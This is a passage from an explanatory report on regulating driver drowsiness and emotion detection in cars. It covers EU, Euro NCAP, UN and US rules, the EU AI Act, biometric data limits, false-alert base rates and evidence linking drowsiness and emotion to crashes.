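The carmaker runs the validation test itself, either in a simulator or on a real road with a backup, such as a second driver with their own pedals. At least ten of the participants must have had no part in developing the system. Participants learn the KSS beforehand and rate their sleepiness about every five minutes. Instead of the KSS, the carmaker may use brain recordings, PERCLOS or the judgement of three sleep experts watching video, if it can show that the chosen threshold is equivalent.

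A warning counts as correct if the participant's rating just before or after it is 7 or higher, and the test then ends. If the rating rises to 8 or 9 without a warning, this counts as a miss, but the carmaker can continue the test for another five minutes. If the next rating is 7, the miss no longer counts. If it is below 7, the carmaker discards the test's data because the ratings are probably unreliable.

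These rules favour the carmaker. A warning at a rating of 7 counts as a success, but the lack of one doesn't count as a failure. Sleepiness also comes and goes, so a participant who rates herself 7, then 8, then 7 again may have been struggling to stay awake when the system failed to warn her. To stop the carmaker from leaving out participants just because the system did badly, the results must include everyone with at least one correct warning or one miss, unless there was an error in the test or the person's ratings were unreliable.

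The carmaker calculates the sensitivity for each participant and then averages the results. The system passes if it meets either of these criteria:

average sensitivity > 40%

average sensitivity − 1.645 × standard deviation ≥ 20%

The standard deviation measures how much the participants' results differ. In a bell-shaped distribution, 95 percent of people score higher than 1.645 standard deviations below the average. The second criterion is therefore meant to show that the system detects more than a fifth of cases for nearly everyone. For tests on an open road, the two thresholds fall to 35 and 17.5 percent. If the ratings are more than 15 minutes apart, the thresholds rise by 5 and 2.5 percentage points.

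Suppose ten people each take five tests in a simulator and become sleepy in all of them. System A's sensitivities for the ten people are 20, 40, 40, 40, 40, 60, 60, 60, 60 and 80 percent, which average 50. The squared differences from the average total 2,600, so the standard deviation is √(2,600 / 10), or 16.1. The second calculation gives 50 − 1.645 × 16.1, or 23.5 percent, and the system meets both criteria. The table compares it with two other invented systems.

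| System | Sensitivity for each person (%) | Average | Standard deviation | Average − 1.645 × standard deviation | Criteria met |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20, 40, 40, 40, 40, 60, 60, 60, 60, 80 | 50 | 16.1 | 23.5 | Both |
| B | 0, 0, 20, 40, 60, 60, 60, 80, 80, 100 | 50 | 32.6 | −3.6 | First only |
| C | 20, 20, 40, 40, 40, 40, 40, 40, 40, 40 | 36 | 8.0 | 22.8 | Second only |

All three systems pass. System B did not warn two of the ten people in any of their five tests, and System C missed 64 percent of the cases. If a system had to meet both criteria, only System A would pass.

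Carmakers may also have much less data than this, because the minimum is ten cases in total. If each participant contributes one case, each person's sensitivity is either 0 or 100 percent, and a system that warns five of the ten people passes with an average of 50 percent. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 19 to 81 percent.

### No limit on false alarms

The Commission's text defines a false positive, but neither criterion uses it. Participants who stay alert throughout do not affect the result. A system that chimed every five minutes, whatever the driver was doing, would have a sensitivity of 100 percent, because it would always chime close to any rating of 7 or more.

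Such a system would still break a general requirement that carmakers "avoid or minimise the system error rate" in real driving. But the text sets no maximum error rate, so the requirement is hard to enforce against a system that only annoys drivers.

A technical service, which carries out checks for the approval authority, reviews the carmaker's report. It may ask for the raw data from selected drives, including data the carmaker excluded. It also runs a demonstration designed by the carmaker, which the system passes as soon as it gives a warning. If the system gives no warning, the technical service may repeat the demonstration up to twice. A pass confirms that the warning works under conditions the carmaker chose, but the evidence of how the system performs with sleepy drivers comes from the carmaker's own test.

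For trucks, Euro NCAP aims to improve on this by rewarding systems that exceed the minimum sensitivity and also produce few false detections. But its *Occupant Monitoring Test Protocol* for trucks requires no formal test of systems that infer drowsiness from driving, and assessors use a file of evidence much like the one for EU approval.

### Euro NCAP's points for drowsiness and sleep

Euro NCAP's car ratings are voluntary, but a good rating helps sell a car. Under Euro NCAP's *Driver Engagement Protocol* (2026), a car can earn up to 25 points for driver monitoring. Fifteen are for detecting distraction, with five each for long looks away from the road, repeated short looks away and phone use. The other ten are for states that a driver can't end just by looking back at the road.

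The system can earn points only if it is on at the start of every trip, cannot be turned off with a single quick push of a button, and does not let the driver adjust its sensitivity. The carmaker must also show that the system works for the required range of drivers and conditions.

The carmaker submits a dossier describing its system and test results at least two months before Euro NCAP's own tests begin. Euro NCAP's *Driver Monitoring Dossier Guidance* (2025) recommends detection rates and limits on false alerts. The table lists these recommended values with the definitions and points.

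| State | Definition | Points | Recommended detection rate | Recommended false alerts an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drowsiness | KSS above 7, or an equivalent | 2 | 40% | 0.5, shared with other impairment |
| Other impairment, such as from alcohol or drugs | The carmaker explains its method | 2 | Not set | 0.5, shared with drowsiness |
| Microsleep | Eyes closed for 1 to 2 seconds | 2 | 40% | 0.01 |
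| Sleep | Eyes closed for at least 3 seconds | 2 | 40% | 0.005 |
| Unresponsive driver | Eyes closed for at least 6 seconds, or no look back at the road within 3 seconds of a distraction warning | 2 | 60% | 0.001 |

A warning alone earns half a point for each of the first four states, and the remaining points depend on changes to braking and lane support. The points for an unresponsive driver depend entirely on the car's ability to slow down and stop safely.

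Carmakers may use other evidence besides eye-closure times. For example, a system can treat a one-second closure more seriously if the driver has been growing drowsy for half an hour. Euro NCAP expects drowsiness detection from 50 km/h, a lower speed than the EU rule sets. It also allows the system up to ten minutes of driving at that speed to learn what is normal on each trip, which again raises the problem of a driver who sets off already drowsy.

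Points for detecting alcohol or drug impairment are new in 2026, according to *Euro NCAP*, an article by the European Transport Safety Council. No points are available for detecting stress, anger or any other emotion, so adding such a feature doesn't directly improve a carmaker's rating.

### What the recommended values mean

Euro NCAP states that its recommended values for distraction are not pass marks and describes those for drowsiness and sleep as guidance. A carmaker could report a detection rate below 40 percent and still receive the points if the rest of its evidence was convincing. Version 1.1 of the guide, from October 2025, was still current in July 2026, when it appeared on Euro NCAP's *Safe Driving* page beside newer versions of the protocol and test procedure.

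The 40 percent figure for drowsiness matches the first threshold in the EU rule. Euro NCAP mainly adds a limit on false alerts, allowing one every two hours for drowsiness and one every 200 hours for sleep. The stricter limit for sleep makes sense because a sleep warning has to be more urgent than a drowsiness warning, and because closed eyes are easier to detect than drowsiness.

The guide suggests measuring false alerts over 30 to 100 hours of ordinary daytime driving and the same amount at night. This is plenty for drowsiness alerts, since a system at the recommended limit would give 30 to 100 false ones in that time. The rarest alerts need far more driving. A system that gave no false alerts for an unresponsive driver in 200 hours could plausibly still have a true rate as high as 0.015 an hour, which is 15 times the recommended limit.

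The guide also doesn't say how many people are needed to test drowsiness and sleep detection, whereas the EU rule requires ten. For the false-alert recordings, it suggests a minimum of one person in each category, such as one with eyes that open 6 to 8 mm. Testing one person can't show how often a system gives false alarms to drivers with narrow eyes in general.

### Testing sleep detection by closing the eyes

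Euro NCAP judges drowsiness and alcohol detection mainly from the dossier because it can't easily make a test driver drowsy, but it reserves the right to investigate. It tests microsleep and sleep detection directly. In its *Driver Monitoring Test Procedure* (2026), a tester drives straight at 20 to 80 km/h, watches the road for four seconds, and then closes her eyes with her head upright.

In the microsleep test, the test driver keeps her eyes closed for up to four seconds, and the car should warn her at the time the carmaker has declared, between one and two seconds. In the sleep test, she keeps them closed for up to seven seconds, and the warning is due at three. Both tests allow a tolerance of 0.2 seconds. To test how the car responds to an unresponsive driver, she keeps her eyes closed for at least 13 seconds, until the car has warned her and finished its emergency manoeuvre. Alternatively,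 she stares at her lap for at least 14 seconds.

The tester is awake throughout, so the test measures whether the system detects closed eyes. That is reasonable for a safety device, because a driver with closed eyes is in danger whatever the reason. But the test can't measure how the system would respond to a driver who falls asleep with her eyes half open, or whose head drops out of the camera's view.

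In each test, the tester wears a cap, a brimless hat, dark sunglasses or a face mask, chosen at random. The lighting is easier than on many real drives because the procedure rules out strong shadows across the test area and driving towards or away from the sun in direct sunlight. Evidence that the system works in low sun therefore has to come from the dossier.

Euro NCAP also drives each car on public roads, which is its main independent check for false alarms. The tester notes any unjustified warning, such as one for drowsiness when she feels fully alert. If drivers would find a feature seriously annoying, Euro NCAP can withhold or withdraw the points for it. This gives carmakers a reason to limit false alarms, which the EU acceptance criteria don't give them. However, the result depends partly on how a few testers look and drive.

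### The UN regulations

Countries outside the EU can adopt similar requirements through UN vehicle regulations. Under a 1958 agreement, countries that apply the same regulation accept one another's approvals, so a carmaker can have a system tested once and sell it in many markets.

In March 2026 the agreement's members approved two new regulations based on the EU rules, No. 182 on drowsiness warnings and No. 183 on distraction warnings. Both passed 35 to none, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Driver Drowsiness and Attention Warning (DDAW) System* (2026) and *Advanced Driver Distraction Warning (ADDW) systems* (2026). The EU had decided in advance to vote for them, and the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (EU) 2026/563* (2026) states that they will bind the EU.

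GlobalAutoRegs' *WP.29* (2026), a status note from June, gives 20 October 2026 as the expected date for the new UN regulations to enter into force. Each government still decides whether to apply them and when to make the warnings compulsory in new cars.

A UN working group is already drafting revisions to both regulations. It has asked to continue until October 2028, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *DDADWS informal group status report to GRSG*. If the first drowsiness regulation copies the EU's acceptance criteria, it will also have no limit on false alarms, and the revision could add one.

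### Impaired driving in the United States

In the Infrastructure Investment and Jobs Act of November 2021, the US Congress instructed the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety agency, to require technology in new passenger vehicles that can prevent or limit driving by an impaired person, not just warn them. The technology may identify impairment by monitoring how the person drives, detecting a blood alcohol level at or above the legal limit, or both. It must work passively, without the driver having to blow into a tube.

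The law set a deadline of 15 November 2024 for the final rule. NHTSA published an advance notice in January 2024 to gather information before proposing a rule, then missed the deadline. The law allows an extension of up to three years and gives carmakers two to three years to comply after the final rule, so the requirement could take effect as late as November 2030.

A driver-facing camera could help, but the task would be harder than in Europe. Alcohol and lack of sleep can both slow a driver's reactions and make the eyelids droop, so a camera may detect that something is wrong without identifying the cause. An error would also do more harm. An unnecessary chime is a nuisance, but a system that wrongly prevents a sober nurse from driving home after a night shift could leave her stranded.

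### Emotion and fatigue in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 treats emotion and fatigue differently. It defines an emotion recognition system as one that identifies or infers people's emotions or intentions from their biometric data, such as facial images. Its preamble lists happiness, sadness and anger among the emotions covered. The preamble excludes physical states such as pain and fatigue, and gives systems that detect fatigue in professional pilots or drivers to prevent accidents as an example of this exclusion.

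The preamble also excludes software that detects an obvious expression, such as a smile or a frown, without using it to infer an emotion. Software that measures a driver's lowered brow is therefore outside the definition unless it also concludes that the driver is angry.

Stress is harder to classify because the EU AI Act's preamble lists it neither as an emotion nor as a physical state. A carmaker could argue that a raised pulse is physical, but a system that reports "stressed" is inferring how the driver feels. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on prohibited AI practices treat general monitoring of workers' stress as covered by the ban.

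The Act bans software that infers people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. This affects professional drivers, because a lorry cab or taxi is a workplace. A haulage company could not use a camera to score its drivers' moods for performance reviews. It could use a fatigue warning, because detecting fatigue isn't emotion recognition. A system that detected rage in a bus driver to prevent a crash might qualify for the safety exception, but the Commission interprets that exception narrowly in its guidelines. The company would have to show that the system served safety, which is difficult because the evidence linking facial expressions to anger is weak.

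The ban doesn't cover private cars on private trips. Carmakers may offer emotion recognition in them, but the Act classes it as high-risk and sets requirements for risk management, data quality, documentation and human oversight. Organisations that use emotion recognition must also tell the people exposed to it. This would apply to a taxi company, for example, but not to someone driving her own car for personal reasons.

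Most of the Act's high-risk requirements don't apply directly to AI that is a safety component of a type-approved vehicle, meaning one whose design an authority has approved before sale. Instead, the Commission must take those requirements into account when it writes future vehicle rules. A camera-based drowsiness warning would normally fall under this arrangement. A feature that chooses music to suit the driver's mood has no safety function, so the ordinary rules for emotion recognition would apply. It is less clear how the Act treats an emotion estimate that is also used to adjust the brakes, because it could belong to both groups.

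The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, and the duty to inform people since 2 August 2026. Under the Act's original timetable, the high-risk rules were to apply to emotion recognition from 2 August 2026 and to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest. The later dates apply only if the European Parliament and the Council have adopted the change, so a carmaker planning an emotion feature needs to check the Act's current text.

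### Limits on biometric data

The EU drowsiness rule requires systems to work, in normal operation, without biometric information about anyone in the vehicle, including facial recognition. A system may continuously record and keep only the data it needs to function, and must do so in a closed loop, so the data stay inside the system. The parent law, Regulation (EU) 2019/2144, applies similar limits to distraction warnings. It also bars third parties from accessing the data and requires that the data be deleted immediately after processing.

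The drowsiness rule doesn't define biometric information. In EU data protection law, biometric data are those that allow or confirm a person's identification. Under that definition, a system may measure how far an eyelid has closed as long as it doesn't use the measurement to identify the driver. The Commission must have had a similar definition in mind, because the same rule allows physiological measures as a secondary source. The AI Act uses a broader definition that doesn't depend on identification, so a face image can be biometric data under that Act but not under data protection law.

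These limits make it harder to store a personal baseline. A system would probably break the rule if its drowsiness warning depended on recognising the driver's face and loading their usual eye opening from earlier trips. The car could instead identify the driver by their key or a profile they select, although the baseline would be wrong if someone with narrower eyes borrowed the key. It could also learn a new baseline on every trip, which requires no data from earlier trips.

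Because the data must be deleted, the driver or an investigator may also be unable to find out later why the system gave a warning, or why it gave none before a crash. A carmaker that wants recordings from customers' cars to improve its software would need to collect them separately from the mandatory warning system and have a legal basis under data protection law.

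## Acting on an estimate: warnings, interventions and false alarms

The rule a car uses to respond to an estimate of the driver's state should account for how likely the estimate is to be right and how much harm a mistaken response would do. Showing a coffee-cup icon to an alert driver does little harm, but stopping her car on a motorway could kill someone.

### Responses and the cost of a mistake

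The table lists the main responses, starting with those that do least harm if the driver was fit to drive all along.

| Response | Cost if the driver is fit to drive | What she can do about it |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestion to rest | A moment's annoyance | Ignore it |
| Loud alarm | A fright, and less trust in the next alarm | Ignore it |
| Earlier braking and stronger lane support | Occasional braking or steering she didn't need | Wait for the estimate to change or the trip to end |
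| Emergency stop | A stationary or crawling car in traffic | Respond, which ends the manoeuvre |
| Refusal to drive | Being stranded | Find another way to travel |
| Report to an employer or insurer | Lost work or a higher premium | Dispute it later, perhaps without the video |

A simple calculation shows how much confidence each response needs. Let *p* be the probability that the driver really is impaired, *B* the benefit of responding correctly and *C* the cost of responding by mistake. Responding is worthwhile on average when

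*p* > *C* / (*B* + *C*)

Suppose, using invented values, that a correct rest suggestion has a benefit of 200 and a wrong one does harm of 1. The suggestion is then worth making if the probability that it is correct is above 1 in 201, or about 0.5 percent. If a justified emergency stop has a benefit of 1,000 and a mistaken one does harm of 500, the probability that the stop is justified has to exceed about 33 percent. This calculation treats each response separately. In practice, twenty wrong suggestions do more than twenty times the harm of one, because the driver learns to ignore later suggestions.

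A system that can refuse to let someone drive needs a very low error rate because it would make that decision on every trip. If it wrongly refused one trip in 1,000, someone who makes three trips a day would be stranded about once a year.

Reporting alerts to an employer causes no danger on the road, but false alerts accumulate. Euro NCAP recommends a limit of 0.5 false drowsiness alerts an hour. At that rate, a lorry driver who stayed alert through a 40-hour week at the wheel would collect 20. A colleague with narrower eyes might collect more, so a manager who ranked the two by their alerts could be ranking them by the width of their eyes rather than by drowsiness. EU law restricts the data that mandatory warning systems may keep, and it bans most emotion recognition at work.

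### Braking earlier for an impaired driver

Most of Euro NCAP's points for drowsiness and sleep depend on the car changing how it brakes and keeps its lane. Many cars already warn the driver of a likely collision ahead and brake automatically if she doesn't react. Under the protocol, the warning, the braking or both must start at least 200 milliseconds earlier for an impaired driver than for an attentive one, to allow for slower reactions. This must happen at least when the car approaches a stationary car, a stationary motorcycle or a slower car from behind.

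Starting automatic braking 200 milliseconds earlier can prevent a collision. Suppose a car is approaching a stationary car at 80 km/h and brakes at 8 metres per second squared. It travels 4.4 metres in 200 milliseconds. If braking that much earlier lets it stop just in time, braking at the normal time would have meant hitting the stationary car at about 30 km/h. An earlier warning without earlier braking would help only a driver who is awake enough to react.

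A false estimate of drowsiness is less of a problem if the car responds by setting its brakes to engage earlier rather than sounding an alarm. The new setting affects braking only if the car's forward sensors also detect something in its path, so an alert driver may finish her trip without noticing the change.

The driver can't restore the normal setting. It returns at the end of the journey, or earlier if the system can detect that the impaired state has ended. For drowsiness, Euro NCAP allows an early return only if the system also detects microsleep and sleep. The car must also keep an impaired driver from leaving her lane, but it may make lane support less sensitive, or suppress it, when the driver is attentive.

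Carmakers can also delay collision warnings for attentive drivers. Euro NCAP's *Crash Avoidance Frontal Collisions* (2026) permits this if the monitoring system performs well enough on distraction and triggers earlier braking or warnings for drowsiness and sleep. In some harder test situations, the car may suppress its response altogether while the driver is attentive. If monitoring fails or someone turns it off, the normal setting must return within one second.

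This arrangement should reduce unnecessary warnings, but it makes missed drowsiness more dangerous. If a sleepy driver stares ahead with her eyes open, the system may classify her as attentive and give the collision warning later than it would have without a camera.

### From closed eyes to an emergency stop

If a driver's eyes stay closed, a car that follows the Euro NCAP scheme escalates its response within seconds. The distances below assume the car continues at 110 km/h.

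| Time since the eyes closed | Response | Distance travelled |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 seconds | Microsleep warning | 31 to 61 m |
| 3 seconds | Sleep warning, with earlier braking and lane support | 92 m |
| 6 seconds | Separate warning for an unresponsive driver | 183 m |
| 11 seconds at the latest | Emergency manoeuvre begins | 336 m |

A drowsiness warning can be as mild as a list of rest areas on the navigation screen. Once the car detects microsleep or sleep, it may take over speed and steering within the lane, as well as making its safety systems more sensitive.

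The emergency manoeuvre slows the car to a stop, or to less than 10 km/h, while keeping it in a lane and at a safe distance from traffic ahead. The manoeuvre may end in the original lane, a slower lane, the hard shoulder or an emergency bay. According to Optalert, the maker of the drowsiness glasses, international rules for such manoeuvres normally limit braking to 4 metres per second squared and require hazard lights. At that limit, a car needs about 7.6 seconds and 117 metres to stop from 110 km/h. It would therefore stop roughly 450 metres past where the driver closed her eyes.

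A car stopped in a live lane at night is a hazard, so the manoeuvre makes sense only when the alternative is a moving car with nobody in control. The warning before it gives an alert driver a chance to prevent a mistaken stop. This warning can last at most five seconds. The carmaker can make it shorter, but that would leave the driver less time to correct a false estimate.

### How many alerts would be right?

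An alert can come from a system with good test results and still probably be wrong, because drowsiness is rare in ordinary driving. Suppose a driver has one drowsy episode in 100 hours. The system detects 40 percent of episodes and gives 0.5 false alerts an hour, the values that Euro NCAP recommends. Over 100 hours, that gives:

true alerts: 1 × 0.40 = 0.4

false alerts: 100 × 0.5 = 50

Only 0.4 of 50.4 alerts, or 0.8 percent, are correct. Someone who drives an hour a day would get a false alert every other day and a correct one about every eight months. The next table shows the results under different assumptions.

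| Assumption | Episodes in 100 hours | Detected | False alerts an hour | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drowsiness, starting case | 1 | 40% | 0.5 | 0.8% |
| Twice the detection rate | 1 | 80% | 0.5 | 1.6% |
| A driver who is often tired | 10 | 40% | 0.5 | 7.4% |
| A tenth of the false alerts | 1 | 40% | 0.05 | 7.4% |
| Sleep, as common as drowsiness | 1 | 40% | 0.005 | 44% |
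| Sleep, once in 1,000 hours | 0.1 | 40% | 0.005 | 7.4% |

Cutting false alerts by a factor of ten helps much more than doubling the detection rate. With one episode of drowsiness every 100 hours, half the alerts would be right only if false alerts came no more than once every 250 hours. The much stricter limit for sleep would nearly achieve this if sleep were as common as drowsiness, but most drivers fall asleep at the wheel far less often than they feel sleepy.

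The rate of one episode in 100 hours is an assumption. In a large American study of filmed driving, drivers were visibly drowsy 1.57 percent of the time, or about 94 minutes in 100 hours, according to the blog kenthink7 (2016), which summarises the published results. At that rate, about 1.2 percent of alerts would be correct if each episode lasted an hour, and about 7 percent if each lasted ten minutes.

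The recommended value is also a maximum, so a good system may give far fewer false alerts. Some alerts counted as false will reach drivers who are slightly sleepy but below the official threshold, and who may still benefit. A system can also withhold uncertain estimates, though it will then miss some drowsy drivers.

Euro NCAP recommends a limit of one false alert in 1,000 hours for detecting an unresponsive driver. At that limit, a million cars each driven 300 hours a year would produce 300,000 false alerts a year. Nearly all of them should end when the driver reacts to the warning, but a carmaker needs to know how many don't.

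### How well drowsiness predicts a crash

A correct alert prevents harm only if the detected state makes a crash more likely. Much of the best evidence on which states do comes from naturalistic driving studies, in which researchers put cameras and sensors in volunteers' own cars and record everyday trips. The largest study filmed more than 3,500 people in six parts of the United States between October 2010 and December 2013.

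The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety used these recordings to measure drowsiness before crashes. Trained coders labeled the driver's eyes as open or closed in every frame of video from up to three minutes before each crash. At 15 frames a second, three minutes of video required 2,700 decisions. They then calculated PERCLOS from these labels.

Coders found drowsiness before about 9 percent of 701 crashes, and before 10.8 percent of those serious enough to report to the police, according to *Wake Up Call 2026 Update* (2026), a report from GHSA, the association of US state road safety offices. GHSA considers 9 to 11 percent a safe estimate for relatively minor crashes, though the data are more than ten years old. Estimates for deaths are much less certain. NHTSA gives a range of 2 to 20 percent of annual traffic deaths, and notes that drivers may be reluctant to admit dozing off.

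If drivers are drowsy 1.57 percent of the time but in 9 percent of crashes, drowsiness would seem to raise the risk of a crash about sixfold, whereas the meta-analysis that Uchiyama and colleagues cite found a doubling. The sixfold figure is unreliable because the two percentages probably rest on different ways of judging drowsiness. Still, both figures indicate a higher risk, and drowsiness could plausibly cause crashes by slowing drivers' reactions and closing their eyes.

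Unlike a car, people reviewing a recording can replay a doubtful blink, correct a misplaced eyelid marker and take as long as they need. Even so, the AAA Foundation's coders had to leave out another 204 crashes, more than a fifth of the total, mostly because glare, sunglasses or poor video hid the driver's eyes or the driver wasn't in the seat. A camera system would face many of the same obstructions and have to decide within seconds.

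### Visible emotion and crashes

Tom Dingus and his colleagues at the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute used the same recordings to compare 905 crashes that caused injury or property damage with periods when the driver was alert, attentive and sober. Drivers who were visibly angry, sad, crying or agitated had nearly ten times the crash risk, according to Virginia Tech's *Researchers determine driver risks using large-scale, crash-only naturalistic database* (2016). Driving well above the speed limit raised the risk about 13-fold, and distractions such as handheld phones more than doubled it.

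Such visible emotion was rare, at 0.22 percent of driving time according to kenthink7, or about 13 minutes in 100 hours. If its risk was 9.8 times that of average driving, about 20 of the 905 crashes would have involved it. But Dingus compared it with faultless driving, and if average driving is twice as risky as that, the number falls to about 10. With so few cases, a handful more or fewer would change the result considerably, so the "roughly tenfold" risk could easily be fivefold or fifteenfold.

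The choice of comparison also makes the risk look larger than it would against an ordinary commute in which the driver sometimes adjusts the radio. Young's *Adjusted Crash Odds Ratio Estimates of Driver Behavior Errors* re-estimates some of the study's other results, including the original figure of 12.8 for speeding. It covers reckless or improper manoeuvres but does not cover emotions.

Even at ten times the usual risk, a driver is unlikely to crash on any one trip. The volunteers drove more than 35 million miles, and these crashes happened about once in 39,000 miles. At ten times that rate, a visibly emotional driver would crash about once in 3,900 miles. Visibly emotional moments are also rare, so if a camera detected 80 percent of them and wrongly flagged only 5 percent of other moments, about 97 percent of its alarms would still be false.

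In *From emotion to safety-critical events*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied 193 emotional driving events totalling 7.8 hours. Drivers usually showed emotion first and then made an error, a sequence that preceded 80 percent of the crashes and 67 percent of the near-crashes. Errors of judgement were more common than errors in handling the car. This order is consistent with emotion contributing to crashes, but every event in the study involved emotion, so it can't show how often calm drivers make the same errors.

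Anger has the clearest link to deliberate risk-taking of any emotion. *Affective Automotive User Interfaces* (2020), a review of research on emotion regulation in the car, cites an on-road study of 44 people, the driving diaries of 100 British drivers and two simulator experiments that all connect anger with aggressive driving. *Expressing Anger Is More Dangerous than Feeling Angry when Driving* (Qu, Dai and colleagues, 2016) reports another simulator study, in which 38 people completed questionnaires on how easily they became angry at the wheel and how they usually expressed it. Those who became angry more easily spent longer speeding, and those who usually expressed their anger verbally or physically were more likely to crash.

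Outward behaviour may predict danger better than a hidden feeling does, which could help a camera system. If shouting and thumping the wheel were good warning signs, the system wouldn't need to infer what the driver felt. But Qu and colleagues' study was small, and it measured people's habits, not their behaviour in the minutes before a crash. The coders at Virginia Tech looked for obvious signs such as crying, so their result provides little evidence about a slight frown, which is much closer to what emotion software usually has to interpret. The link between a frown and a feeling is also weak.

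### Whether drivers stop after a warning

A drowsiness warning prevents a crash only if the driver notices it, believes it and does something useful, such as stopping for a nap. Many drivers already know they are sleepy. In the National Sleep Foundation's *Sleep to drive alert to keep family safe* (2025), more than 60 percent of US adults said they had driven drowsy, as did close to 70 percent of parents. Most of the drowsy drivers in the 1973 North Carolina survey had presumably noticed their sleepiness and kept driving for at least a while, so they would have learned nothing new from a warning chime.

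A driver who takes the warning seriously may still keep driving because there is nowhere to stop or home is only twenty minutes away. GHSA points out that no current system prevents a driver from ignoring the warnings or turning the system off. It recommends other measures alongside these systems, including work schedules that limit fatigue, more rest stops, and rumble strips, the grooves that make a loud noise when a wheel runs over them. Rumble strips need no estimate of the driver's state and sound only when the car is already leaving its lane, so they give few false alarms but leave very little time to react.

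Fleets can respond more forcefully than private drivers because a manager can phone the driver or change the roster. TRL's *Driver State Monitoring Technology Review* (2025), written for the British agency that oversees driver and vehicle standards, covers the information that monitoring systems give fleet managers as well as drivers. In Australia, Wishart's *Emerging Technologies Driver Monitoring Project* (2022) presented a Griffith University pilot of fatigue monitoring.

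The usual way to measure the effect of warnings in a fleet is to record drivers' alerts silently for some weeks, then switch the warnings on and count again. A fall in alerts could have several causes. Drivers may rest more, but they may also learn to avoid the movements that trigger an alert, or block the camera. If the company chose drivers who had just had an unusually bad month, their alerts would probably fall anyway. A stronger test would give warnings to a randomly chosen half of the drivers and compare the two groups' crashes or lane departures, which don't depend on how the software defines an alert. Crashes are rare, so comparing them would require a very large fleet.

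A report from Ron Finemore Transport (2020), an Australian trucking company, argues that effective monitoring would let policymakers manage fatigue driver by driver and make limits on working hours more flexible. Fixed limits treat rested and exhausted drivers alike, but they also protect drivers whose fatigue a camera misses, and PERCLOS has been poor at detecting moderate sleep loss. Partly replacing those limits with a system that detects 40 percent of drowsy episodes could make tired driving more common, even if every alert worked.

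### Calming an angry driver

Designers have proposed gentler responses to anger and stress, such as quiet music or soft cabin lighting. If the estimate is wrong, the worst likely result is that the driver hears a song she dislikes. These responses are therefore easier to justify on weak evidence than sounding an alarm to warn her that she is angry, which might well make her angrier.

It is much less clear whether they make driving safer. Simulator researchers have used soothing music to create a calm condition, as in the experiment on anxious drivers by Yang, He and colleagues, but that experiment didn't test whether music could calm someone who was already upset. A useful trial would first make people angry, for example with slow traffic and a deadline, then play music to a randomly chosen half of them. It would need to measure speeding and following distance as well as mood, because a driver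 can feel better and still follow too closely.

The right response also depends on the cause of the emotion. If a driver is crying because of a phone call, changing the lighting is unlikely to help much, but offering to find a place to stop might.

### Annoyance and switching off

Most published evidence on annoyance concerns driver-assistance systems in general, which also include speed warnings and lane keeping. In a survey for Thatcham Research, a British company that assesses car safety for insurers, 82 percent of UK drivers said these systems made them feel safer. Almost a quarter found the systems distracting, irritating or intrusive, and some of these drivers turned them off, according to Autocar's *The end of bings and bongs?*.

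A survey of more than 1,500 drivers by the consumer organisation Which? found that 54 percent sometimes or always switched off at least one of five main assistance features. These drivers described the features as dangerous, distracting or useless. The survey does not give the share who switch off a drowsiness warning, which may be lower because the warning sounds less often than a speed alert.

A system with a better detection rate can catch fewer drowsy episodes overall if more drivers turn it off. Suppose one system detects 50 percent of episodes but is so annoying that 40 percent of drivers turn it off. Across all drivers, it detects 0.50 × 0.60, or 30 percent of episodes. A less annoying system that detects 40 percent and loses only 10 percent of its users detects 36 percent. This calculation assumes that drivers who turn the system off are no sleepier than the rest. They may include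 many whose eyes or glasses cause frequent false alarms, and who then get no protection.

Which?'s *Is technology ruining new cars?* explains that the mandatory systems come back on whenever the car starts, so a driver who dislikes a warning has to silence it on every trip. An Auto Express tester described turning off lane-keeping assistance as part of a "pre-flight" ritual in every car, until trying the BMW iX3 and Polestar 3, which the tester found much less intrusive. The tester blamed carmakers for taking the cheapest route to Euro NCAP points instead of building systems that work well for drivers.

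Euro NCAP partly blames media and social channels for urging drivers to turn the systems off, which its secretary general, Michiel van Ratingen, called a "worrying trend" in CarSifu's *Drivers are turning off annoying car safety features, say experts*. But Euro NCAP has also changed its own rules. It penalises seriously annoying features and lets carmakers delay or suppress some warnings for attentive drivers, which makes cars quieter without removing the safety systems. How much this reduces safety will depend on how often the camera mistakes a sleepy driver for an attentive one.
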